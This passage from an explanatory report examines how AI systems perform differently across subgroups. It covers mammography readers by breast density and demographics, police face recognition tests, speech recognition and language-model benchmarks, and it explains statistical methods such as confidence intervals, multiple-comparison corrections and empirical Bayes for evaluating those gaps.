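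The length of follow-up also affects these comparisons. Over one year in British Columbia, radiologists had a sensitivity of 92.6% and the AI 89.4%. Over two years, the figures were 83.5% and 84.3%, too close to show which was better. The AI had flagged some of the cancers that radiologists missed and that were found in the second year. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists in Sweden clearly outperformed three AI systems over one year of follow-up, but the AI systems matched them over three years. Since interval cancers are most common in dense breasts, short follow-up probably hides more of the AI's advantage there than elsewhere.

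On this evidence, AI also performs worse in denser breasts, but its performance probably drops less than radiologists' does. In every large study, its scores separated cancers less well in extremely dense breasts. Between the least and most dense groups, however, AI sensitivity fell by 3 percentage points in Norway and 10 in Korea, while radiologists' sensitivity fell by 30 and 17. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the Norwegian figures depend on a generous threshold and the Korean ones rest on few cancers. A stronger test would compare sensitivity with the AI set to give the same number of false alarms as the radiologists in each density category.

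### Calcium, age and ethnicity

Brown-Mulry and colleagues found that the AI had larger weaknesses than its performance in dense breasts. It flagged 83% of invasive cancers but only 55% of cancers in situ. In examinations with specks of calcium, its AUC was 0.80, lower than in any density category. These results are related because cancers in situ often appear only as calcium specks. Graham-Knight and colleagues also found a lower AUC in mammograms with calcium (0.87) than in those without (0.92).

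This weakness could matter most in dense breasts, where radiologists find many cancers only by their calcium specks. Brown-Mulry and colleagues suggest that tomosynthesis may be part of the cause, because its lower resolution and thin slices can make the specks harder to see. The Norwegian results are consistent with that, since Transpara, reading flat mammograms, gave its top score to 94% of the in situ cancers that radiologists had found. But the Norwegian study also used a different product, so the difference could be due to either the software or the type of image.

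The Emory results varied less across personal subgroups, and Brown-Mulry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance by ethnicity or age. At the maker's threshold, however, the AI had a sensitivity of 71% and a false alarm rate of 5% among women under 50, compared with 81% and 12% among women aged 75 and over. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.93 and 0.91, so the AI separated cancers about equally well in both groups, but it tended to give older women higher scores. The AUC alone would not show that the false alarm rate was more than twice as high in the older group.

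Sensitivity was 71% for Black women and 77% for White women, with a false alarm rate of 7% in both groups. A sensitivity gap of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but the study compared many subgroups, so a few such gaps would be expected even if the software performed equally well in all of them.

In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) found larger differences in false alarms. They ran ProFound AI, made by the US company iCAD, on negative tomosynthesis examinations from 4,855 women. False alarms were more common in Black women and less common in Asian women than in White women, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast imaging AI algorithm influenced by patient characteristics*. They were also more common in older women. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood*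 reports that the increase for Black women was 50% and that women with extremely dense breasts may also have more false alarms.

None of the women in this study had cancer, so it measured specificity but not sensitivity. It therefore cannot show whether a group with more false alarms would also have more of its cancers found, as older women did at Emory, or would just have worse results.

The studies all found more false alarms among older women, but their results for Black women differ, with Emory finding no excess. The studies tested different products, and the women may also have differed in other ways. For instance, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that ethnicity no longer predicted false alarms after adjustment for other factors.

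Results on density and false alarms are also mixed. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women with past breast surgery or with metal clips left by a biopsy. Among those with clips only, 58% of women with false alarms had dense breasts, compared with 65% of those the AI had correctly cleared. The share with dense breasts did not differ in the surgery group. The software can flag scars and clips as suspicious, which may explain why density mattered less in these women than in ordinary screening.

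Nguyen advises hospitals to ask vendors about the ethnic and age diversity of their training data, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). That is worth asking, but the Emory results suggest that the diversity of the training data may be a poor guide to performance. The software did about as well in a group that was rare in its training data, although it did worse in a density group that was common. A hospital would learn more from test results for each group.

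### AI alongside radiologists

The studies above all tested AI alone on old images. Most hospitals use it to support radiologists, and the best evidence on that use is the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one or two radiologists then read each one. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

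These figures are averages over all women. If 7% of the cancers were in category d, as in Bergan's data, a gain of 20 percentage points in that category would raise overall sensitivity by only 1.4 points, so most of the trial's 6.7-point gain must have come from other women. The standalone results suggest that women with dense breasts might benefit most, because AI flagged the most cancers missed by radiologists in that group. But a flag helps only if the radiologist acts on it, and radiologists may dismiss a flag when they can see only white tissue.

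The Swedish result may also not apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* acknowledges that more direct research is needed there.

### Setting a threshold for one hospital

A hospital that installs an AI reader can adjust the threshold to suit its own patients. Schurz and colleagues simulated doing this with an unrepresentative sample. They set each of three AI systems' thresholds so that the system found as many cancers in the sample as two radiologists had, then applied those thresholds to a representative population.

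All three systems performed worst in category d. When the researchers left that category out of the sample, the overall AUC hardly changed, because so few women were in it. But the resulting thresholds were too low for the full population, where they raised the number of false alarms by 27% to 35% and the number of cancers found by only 6% to 7%. This is probably because radiologists find a larger share of cancers when the hardest cases are missing, so the AI needs a lower threshold to match them.

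The make of X-ray machine mattered even more. Thresholds set on images from GE machines raised false alarms on Philips images by 63% to 442%, depending on the AI system. Thresholds set on Philips images cut the number of cancers found on GE images by 13% to 33%.

A new version of the software can also change the scores. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version classed 87.1% of screen-detected cancers as high risk, and the newer one classed 93.5% as high risk. Bergan and Koch tested the older version, so their figures by density may not describe the current product.

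One remedy is to use more than one threshold. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) tested separate thresholds for different versions of the software in mammography machines, and with these the AI flagged 91.4% of screen-detected cancers and 34.1% of interval cancers. A hospital could also set thresholds by density, which some AI readers already grade. It would have to choose between equalising sensitivity and equalising false alarms, because the AI's lower AUC in category d means it can't do both. In Bergan's data, the AI already gave false alarms in 12.8% of cancer-free examinations in category d, and lowering the threshold to find more of the hidden tumours would raise that figure.

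## Gaps found when other AI systems are scored by subgroup

Systems that recognise faces, transcribe speech or answer questions can also do much worse than their average for some people or on some inputs. Developers have closed some of these gaps within a year or two, but other gaps have lasted much longer.

### Face analysis since 2018

In the best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. They ran the programs on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of the faces overall, with error rates of 0.3% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program misclassified 6.3% of the faces overall, but 20.8% of those of darker-skinned women.

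In a follow-up audit published the next year, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% for IBM and 1.5% for Microsoft. The companies had learned from the first audit which group to work on, although they may have been improving their programs anyway.

A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs, calculates how similar the faces are, and reports a match if the similarity score is above a threshold. It can miss a match between two photographs of the same person or report a match between photographs of two different people.

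NIST, the US government's standards institute, measured the error rates of face recognition algorithms by demographic group in 2019. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates often differed by a factor of less than three.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives similar figures for each algorithm in its testing programme. For false matches, the testers set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of photographs overall, then compare the rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Both people in a pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes them harder to tell apart than two people picked at random. An algorithm that meets the overall target can still have a false match rate many times higher in one group.

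*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that these differences persisted in the institute's September 2026 results, although the leading algorithms had changed. There has been more progress on estimating age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic differences are falling among the newest algorithms.

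### Police searches in Britain

British police can search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for faces that resemble a suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is an official test of the Cognitec software they use.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database had roughly equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and White groups. The laboratory measured sensitivity with 3,513 searches in which the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. It measured specificity with 3,914 searches in which the database had no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was false.

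With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so no group could do much worse than that average. Differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and searched for people who were not in the database.

| Threshold | Correct matches: everyone | Correct matches: Black men | False matches: everyone | False matches: White people | False matches: Black women |
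|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software gave a false match in 2.7% of searches overall and 9.9% of searches for Black women. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the combined rate for Black people, 5.5%, understates the rate for women and overstates it for men. The rate for White people was 0.04%, which seems to come from a single false match. The rate for Black women was about 250 times as high, and although that ratio is unreliable, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

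Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches in every group, but the rate of missed matches then differed by group. The software missed 17.0% of true matches for Black men and 1.0% for Asian men, with an average of 8.1%. AI systems that read mammograms involve the same trade-off between false positives and missed cancers.

A police force may prefer the lower threshold because it produces more leads. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one known to be biased.

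The false matches mainly affect people whose photographs are in the database, because each match can put an innocent person on a list of candidates. The people wrongly listed usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph, so who is listed also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly listed first, at a threshold of 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The next table compares its estimates with each group's share of those arrests.

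| Group | Share of arrests | Share of people wrongly listed first |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the people wrongly listed would be about nine times their share of arrests. That share would still be small, because police seldom search for them. If police ran equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of the people wrongly listed first.

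Officers check the candidate matches before acting, but people also make many mistakes when comparing faces. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which human error rates reached 32.5% and 34%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face matches in the United States by March 2026.

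The British test used the police database's software, Cognitec version 5.5, although version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. If so, the police were using software with a larger gap between groups than necessary.

### Newer police algorithms

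The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for its new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test. The algorithm found every true match and made no false matches at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale.

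This is a large improvement, and the comparison with Cognitec is unusually fair because both systems were tested on the same data. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the system will treat all groups equally. Most of the laboratory's photographs were of good quality, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If one Black woman in twenty were prone to false matches, a sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

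Some differences reappeared at thresholds outside the perfect range. When the laboratory raised the threshold until the algorithm found only 95% of all true matches, the rate was 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. Poorer photographs tend to lower the scores of true matches, so they might produce similar differences at ordinary thresholds.

Police also use live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The latest official test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. The rate ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, a difference that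 could be due to chance.

With a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, the software produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, involving three people. The published rates imply that five of the seven involved one Black woman. The laboratory called the software equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equality, because with seven alerts a significance test could detect only a very large difference.

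Lower thresholds gave more false alerts and clearer results. At a threshold of 40, the false alert rate was 2.9% overall, 10.2% for Black women and 0.3% for White people, and these differences were significant.

British police guidance suggests that live facial recognition systems should give fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. At a threshold of 50 and with a more realistic watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects about 1 false alert per 1,900 people overall, which meets that standard. It expects about 1 in 375 for Black women, which fails the standard, although this estimate is imprecise. Cutting the watchlist to 1,800 at the same threshold would reduce the rate for Black women to about 1 in 3,700, which would meet the standard.

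The setting also affected how often the software recognised people. The rate varied from 84% to 93% across the five days of filming, a slightly wider range than between demographic groups. Unlike the demographic differences, this one was statistically significant.

Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused live face recognition after a separate Cambridge study found the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people. Essex Police (2026) later said that neither the Cambridge study nor the laboratory's had found an excess of false identifications, and that the software was better at correctly identifying Black men than any other group.

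Higher sensitivity in mammography benefits women because it leads to earlier treatment. On a police watchlist, higher sensitivity for Black men means that a wanted Black man is more likely to be stopped than a wanted White man. The police may count this as good performance in one group, while critics see unequal treatment. Subgroup results can measure the difference, but people will still disagree about whom it harms.

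In November 2026 the British government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Speech and language

Speech recognition had a large gap too. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. The average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

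Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for White speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Even Microsoft's error rate for Black speakers was higher than Apple's for White speakers. The two groups had been interviewed in different places and about different things, but a difference remained on identical short phrases. These figures are historical, because the companies have since changed their systems greatly.

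The simplest subgroup comparison for language models is to ask the same questions in several languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on a benchmark of 11,829 exam questions translated into 29 languages. Accuracy was much lower in languages with little written material online, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Because the questions are the same in every language, differences in subject or difficulty cannot explain the gap, though translation errors might explain part of it. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the gap may now be smaller.

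### Simple questions in text and images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all from Google, wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and asked 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each question six times.

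A model's ordinary score is the share of all its answers that are correct. The researchers also estimated how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. If c of the six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is:

chance for one question = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The result for the group is the product of the chances for the four questions. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six. Its ordinary score is 96%, but its consistency score is 33%, because C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15.

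The five best models had ordinary scores of 96% to 98% and an average consistency score of 86%. The table shows those five and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The last two columns break down the consistency score by type of task.

| Model | Ordinary score | Consistency score | Mathematical and rule-based tasks | Vision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
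| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

The drop from the ordinary score to the consistency score is a difference between two measures, so it is not a subgroup gap. Part of the drop arises because the consistency score requires 16 correct answers in a row. A model with the same 2.2% error rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, but with errors that occurred at random, would meet that requirement only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, most of which it got wrong every time.

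When scored by type of task, Gemini 4 Carbon was almost perfectly consistent on mathematical and rule-based tasks but failed on three in ten groups of vision tasks. Its ordinary score of 95.6% does not show this gap. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. A language model assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

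The 73% share of visual errors depends on the case mix, as does the share of missed cancers in each density category. Images accompanied 58% of the questions, and a benchmark with fewer images would have produced a smaller share of visual errors. The consistency score for each type of task is a better guide for a company that knows what work it will give the model.

People and the models were weakest on different types of questions. On the questions the researchers first considered, people were most accurate on vision tasks (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-based ones (76%). On the final questions, the models were least accurate on vision tasks (83%) and most accurate on mathematical and rule-based ones (98%). Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the task types can be compared, not the percentages. Still, someone who assumes that a model will do well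 on whatever people find easy would trust it most on vision tasks, where the models were least accurate.

Giving a model more time to reason helped mainly with text. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks. People could usually answer the vision questions in about a minute, so the images contained the necessary information. The weakness on vision tasks therefore differs from masking in dense breasts, where the X-ray may contain too little information for any reader.

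The gap between mathematical and vision tasks is smaller in newer models. It fell from 40 percentage points in Claude Fable 5.1 to 21 in Claude Fable 5.2, and from 19 in GPT-6 Astra to 8 in GPT-6.2 Astra.

These scores probably understate how well the models handle everyday questions, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong. It is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how common they are in ordinary use.

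Even a narrow category can hide a weak spot. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions required the same reasoning but had 11 wrong answers in total.

### Models moved to a new hospital

Researchers have often found that AI models with higher accuracy on familiar data are also more accurate, on average, on data from a new place. A hospital might therefore reasonably choose the model that was most accurate elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how misleading that average can be in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

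The researchers searched the new data for sets of cases in which the usual pattern was reversed and the models that were most accurate on the original data were the least accurate. In some standard tests, such cases made up more than half of the new data. A hospital that chose the model with the best average accuracy would have chosen one of the worst for patients like these.

One likely reason is that the best models at the first site had learned shortcuts that did not work at the second. The researchers looked for cases where the pattern failed, so their result shows how large a hidden group can be, but not the error rate for a group a hospital could name in advance. A hospital would still need to find out what the affected patients had in common.

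*When More is Less* (2023) used a simpler check for models that detect disease. It measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each of two hospitals, then reported the lowest of the four figures, which can be high only if the model does well for every group. It also found that adding training data from a second hospital can make the weakest group's results worse.

### How the gaps compare

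The table gives error rates, so lower figures are better. For *Humanity's First Exam*, an error means failing to answer all 16 times correctly.

| System and test | Error | Overall | Best subgroup | Worst subgroup | Has the gap narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, *Gender Shades*, 2018 | Wrong gender | 12.1% | 0.3%, lighter-skinned men | 34.7%, darker-skinned women | Yes, within a year |
| Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | False match | 2.7% | 0.0%, White men | 9.9%, Black women | None with Idemia on the same data |
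| Cognitec, threshold 0.90 | Missed match | 8.1% | 1.0%, Asian men | 17.0%, Black men | None with Idemia on the same data |
| Corsight, threshold 55 | Missed match | 10.7% | 5.7%, Black men | 13.5%, White men | Difference could be due to chance |
| Five speech systems, 2020 | Word errors | – | 19%, White speakers | 35%, Black speakers | Systems have since changed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, *Humanity's First Exam* | Any of 16 answers wrong | 7.6% | 1.7%, mathematical and rule-based tasks | 11.1%, reasoning and language tasks | Yes, compared with GPT-6 Astra on vision |
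| Claude Fable 5.2, *Humanity's First Exam* | Any of 16 answers wrong | 26.3% | 16.7%, mathematical and reasoning tasks | 37.6%, vision tasks | Yes, compared with Fable 5.1 |

These figures measure different kinds of error, so they do not show which technology is the most unequal. A word error rate counts errors within a recording, most of them minor, while one false match can lead to an arrest. Random guessing would be right about half the time when choosing between two genders, but almost never when searching 180,000 faces for one person. False match rates, unlike word error rates, also rise with the size of the database.

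The consistency scores in *Humanity's First Exam* are the hardest to compare with the rest because one wrong answer in 16 counts as a complete failure. This makes the error rates and the gaps between tasks look larger than they would if each answer were scored separately.

Ratios and differences can also rank the same gaps differently. Cognitec's false match rates for Black women and White people differ by a factor of about 250 but by only ten percentage points. The speech error rates differ by less than a factor of two but by 16 points. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many people a system will affect, because it can be multiplied by the size of the group.

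## How to measure a subgroup's performance and interpret a gap

A performance gap between two subgroups may reflect a weakness in the system, a different mix of cases in each group, or chance. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to make several decisions before running the system. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* describes these decisions using face recognition as its main example, and most apply equally to mammography.

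### Choosing and labelling the subgroups

A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance, for instance that an AI reader has lower sensitivity in extremely dense breasts than in fatty ones. It has to account for every other factor that could produce the same result. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps that a later study can then test. Most well-known evaluations of AI systems are exploratory because confirmatory ones are difficult to design. *Gender Shades*, for example, used official portraits with fairly constant lighting and pose, but did not account for age, glasses or hairstyle.

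Evaluators often choose subgroups that are already disadvantaged, because a system that performs poorly for them could add to existing injustice. A known way the system could fail, such as masking in dense breasts, is also a good reason to choose a subgroup.

Narrow subgroups are more informative but contain fewer cases. Merging categories c and d in the Kniss data gives a group with about 780 cancers, which is enough to estimate sensitivity precisely, but the estimate is far too high for women with extremely dense breasts (category d). Researchers quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *How dense breasts can skew screening sensitivity* advise keeping the two categories separate for this reason.

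Every case then needs a subgroup label. Labelling skin tone instead of race avoids assigning people an identity they might reject, but an evaluator who records only skin tone can conclude little about racial groups.

Evaluators need reliable outcome labels as well as carefully chosen subgroups. If the recorded diagnoses are wrong in ways nobody can identify, the subgroup results are meaningless.

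Groups also tend to differ in ways other than the one being studied. In 2019 NIST found more missed matches for Asian faces than for Black or White ones, but it noted that the time between the two photographs being compared also differed between the groups and might explain the result. An evaluator can hold such a factor constant, but this may hide part of the gap. Poor lighting reduces the accuracy of face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test with only well-lit photographs would understate the gap. Testing every group in a range of lighting conditions avoids this but requires more photographs.

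Results also depend on which part of the system the evaluator tests. Face recognition software can identify only the faces it has first detected, so a test that includes only detected faces leaves out everyone whose face the software missed.

Reporting errors instead of successes makes gaps easier to notice. If a door camera recognises 98% of employees in one group and 99% in another, the difference looks trivial, but the camera locks out 2% of the first group, twice the rate of the second.

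### How many cases a subgroup needs

Kniss and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 61.8% in category d. The rates in Allegretto and Hall imply that this figure is based on about 69 cancers, of which radiologists found about 42. Category d accounted for 3.8% of 301,400 screens, or about 11,450, with 3.7 cancers found and 2.3 missed per 1,000 screens.

Another 69 cancers from similar women would probably give a somewhat different percentage. The standard error measures this variation. If s is the sensitivity and n is the number of cancers, then:

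standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

For category d, the standard error is √(0.618 × 0.382 ÷ 69), or 5.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table uses the Wilson method, a version of this calculation that works better for small samples.

| Category | Screens | Cancers | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
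| a | 26,500 | 98 | 92.8% | 86% to 96% |
| b | 152,200 | 940 | 90.1% | 88% to 92% |
| c | 111,200 | 710 | 81.0% | 78% to 84% |
| d | 11,450 | 69 | 61.8% | 50% to 72% |

To judge a gap, an evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference itself. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. In the study, sensitivity was 31 points lower in category d than in category a, with an interval from 18 to 44 points. The gap is therefore almost certainly real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 31 points.

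The same formula gives the number of cancers needed for a chosen precision. If h is the acceptable margin on either side, then:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ h²

A margin of 5 points in category d requires about 360 cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 screens, that means about 60,000 screens of women with extremely dense breasts. These women account for only 3.8% of screens, so the study would need about 1.6 million screens in total, more than five times as many as Kniss and colleagues had.

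Hospitals keep old mammograms, so evaluators of an AI reader can collect 360 known cancers in extremely dense breasts from many archives instead of running the AI on 1.6 million examinations. Including extra cases from category d doesn't distort sensitivity within that category, provided that the collection has the right share of interval cancers. It does distort the overall average, which the evaluators have to reweight to match the true mix of breast densities.

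Specificity is much easier to estimate, because nearly all the women screened have no cancer. In the Kniss data it was 93.3% in category d, with a margin of error of about half a point. It was slightly lower in category c, at 92.5%, which is surprising because dense tissue usually causes more false alarms. Kniss and colleagues suggested that the small number of women in category d might be responsible. With more than 11,000 screens in category d, chance seems unlikely to explain a difference of 0.8 points. However, the calculation assumes that all screens are independent, and the average woman in the study had nearly three.

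Treating related cases as independent can be a serious mistake. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the speech recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had used to compare Black and White speakers. There were 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. A system that struggles with one person's accent will probably do badly on all of that person's recordings, so each new recording adds less information than a new speaker would. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent cases:

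effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

m is the number of recordings per speaker, about 41, and r is the correlation between errors on recordings by the same person. If r were 0.2, the 4,282 recordings would provide only as much information as about 480 independent ones.

When Herlihy and colleagues averaged the results for each speaker first, the confidence intervals became much wider. The evidence for separate effects of race and gender remained strong. Analysis of individual recordings had suggested an additional effect for particular combinations of race and gender, but the analysis by speaker gave no good evidence for it.

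### Correcting for many comparisons

Evaluators usually call a gap significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a system performs equally well in every subgroup and an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons, the probability that at least one gap will be significant by chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if its P-value is below 0.25%.

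*Development and internal validation of a task-conditioned multimodal radiology–pathology model* describes an AI model tested on 185 breast cancer patients. The model had nine tasks, such as predicting a tumour's stage or grade, and the researchers compared its accuracy on each task by age, breast density and number of mammogram views. That gives 27 comparisons, of which one or two would be significant on average by chance alone.

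The largest difference by age was in predicting the part of the stage that describes the tumour itself, mainly its size. The model was right for 60 of 78 patients under 50 (77%) and 63 of 107 older patients (59%). This gap of 18 percentage points has a P-value of about 0.01, which would look convincing in a single planned comparison. With 27 comparisons, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0019, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The study rightly calls its subgroup results exploratory.

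Correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, an evaluator needs about 900 cancers in each of the two groups. Correcting for 20 comparisons raises that number to about 1,700. The increase is much smaller if the evaluator names three or four important subgroups in advance instead of testing every subgroup.

For exploratory work, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps the evaluator reports, rather than the chance of any false finding. This is reasonable if a later study will check the results.

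The lack of a statistically significant gap doesn't show that a test performs equally well in two groups. To show that, an evaluator must decide how large a gap would be acceptable, then collect enough cases for the entire confidence interval of the difference to fall within that limit. The Emory study of Lunit's software had too few cancers in density category d to show equality within even ten percentage points.

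### Using data from related groups

Subgroups defined by several traits shrink quickly as traits are added. Herlihy and colleagues used the hospital records of 5,000 diabetes patients to test a model that predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age group and ethnicity had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

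Statistical models can improve the estimate for a small group by using data from the other groups. In a method called empirical Bayes, the estimate is a compromise between the group's own result and the average:

estimate = average + weight × (group's own result − average)

weight = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose an AI reader finds 86% of a hospital's cancers but only four of the ten in extremely dense breasts. The true sensitivity in that group may be 40%, or the hospital may have had a run of unusually difficult cases. If the true sensitivities of different groups typically vary by about ten points around the average, the group's own 40% gets a weight of 0.45, the overall 86% gets the rest, and the estimate is 65%. If the reader had found 40 of 100 cancers instead, the group's own data would be more reliable, so its weight would rise to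 0.89 and the estimate would be 45%.

Herlihy and colleagues use a more detailed method, structured regression. It predicts each group's result by adding up contributions from sex, age, ethnicity and other facts, such as how often the patients had been in hospital. Each exact combination of traits also has a contribution of its own. The method chooses the contributions that minimise:

sum of (predicted result − observed result)² ÷ sampling variance + λ × total size of the contributions

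If λ is zero, every group keeps its own observed result. If λ is very large, all groups get the same average. The method tries several values of λ and keeps the one that best predicts data it has set aside.

Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on 20 samples of 5,000 drawn from about 74,000 hospital admissions, comparing the estimates with the results for the full data. The method was much more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise require about 56% more data. Simpler methods such as empirical Bayes were similarly accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

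*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to several customers of the same AI developer. One hospital may have too few cancers in category d to evaluate its AI reader, but 50 hospitals together may have plenty. SureMap starts from the pattern across all the customers and adjusts it to each customer's own results, which get more weight in groups with more cases. It allows for a shift shared by all groups, shifts for each trait such as age or sex, and a separate shift for each combination of traits.

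SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate to estimate how large these shifts are likely to be. This formula estimates the error of the results without setting any data aside. The customers need to share only each group's average result, the number of cases and a measure of how much results vary, so a hospital could take part without disclosing patient records.

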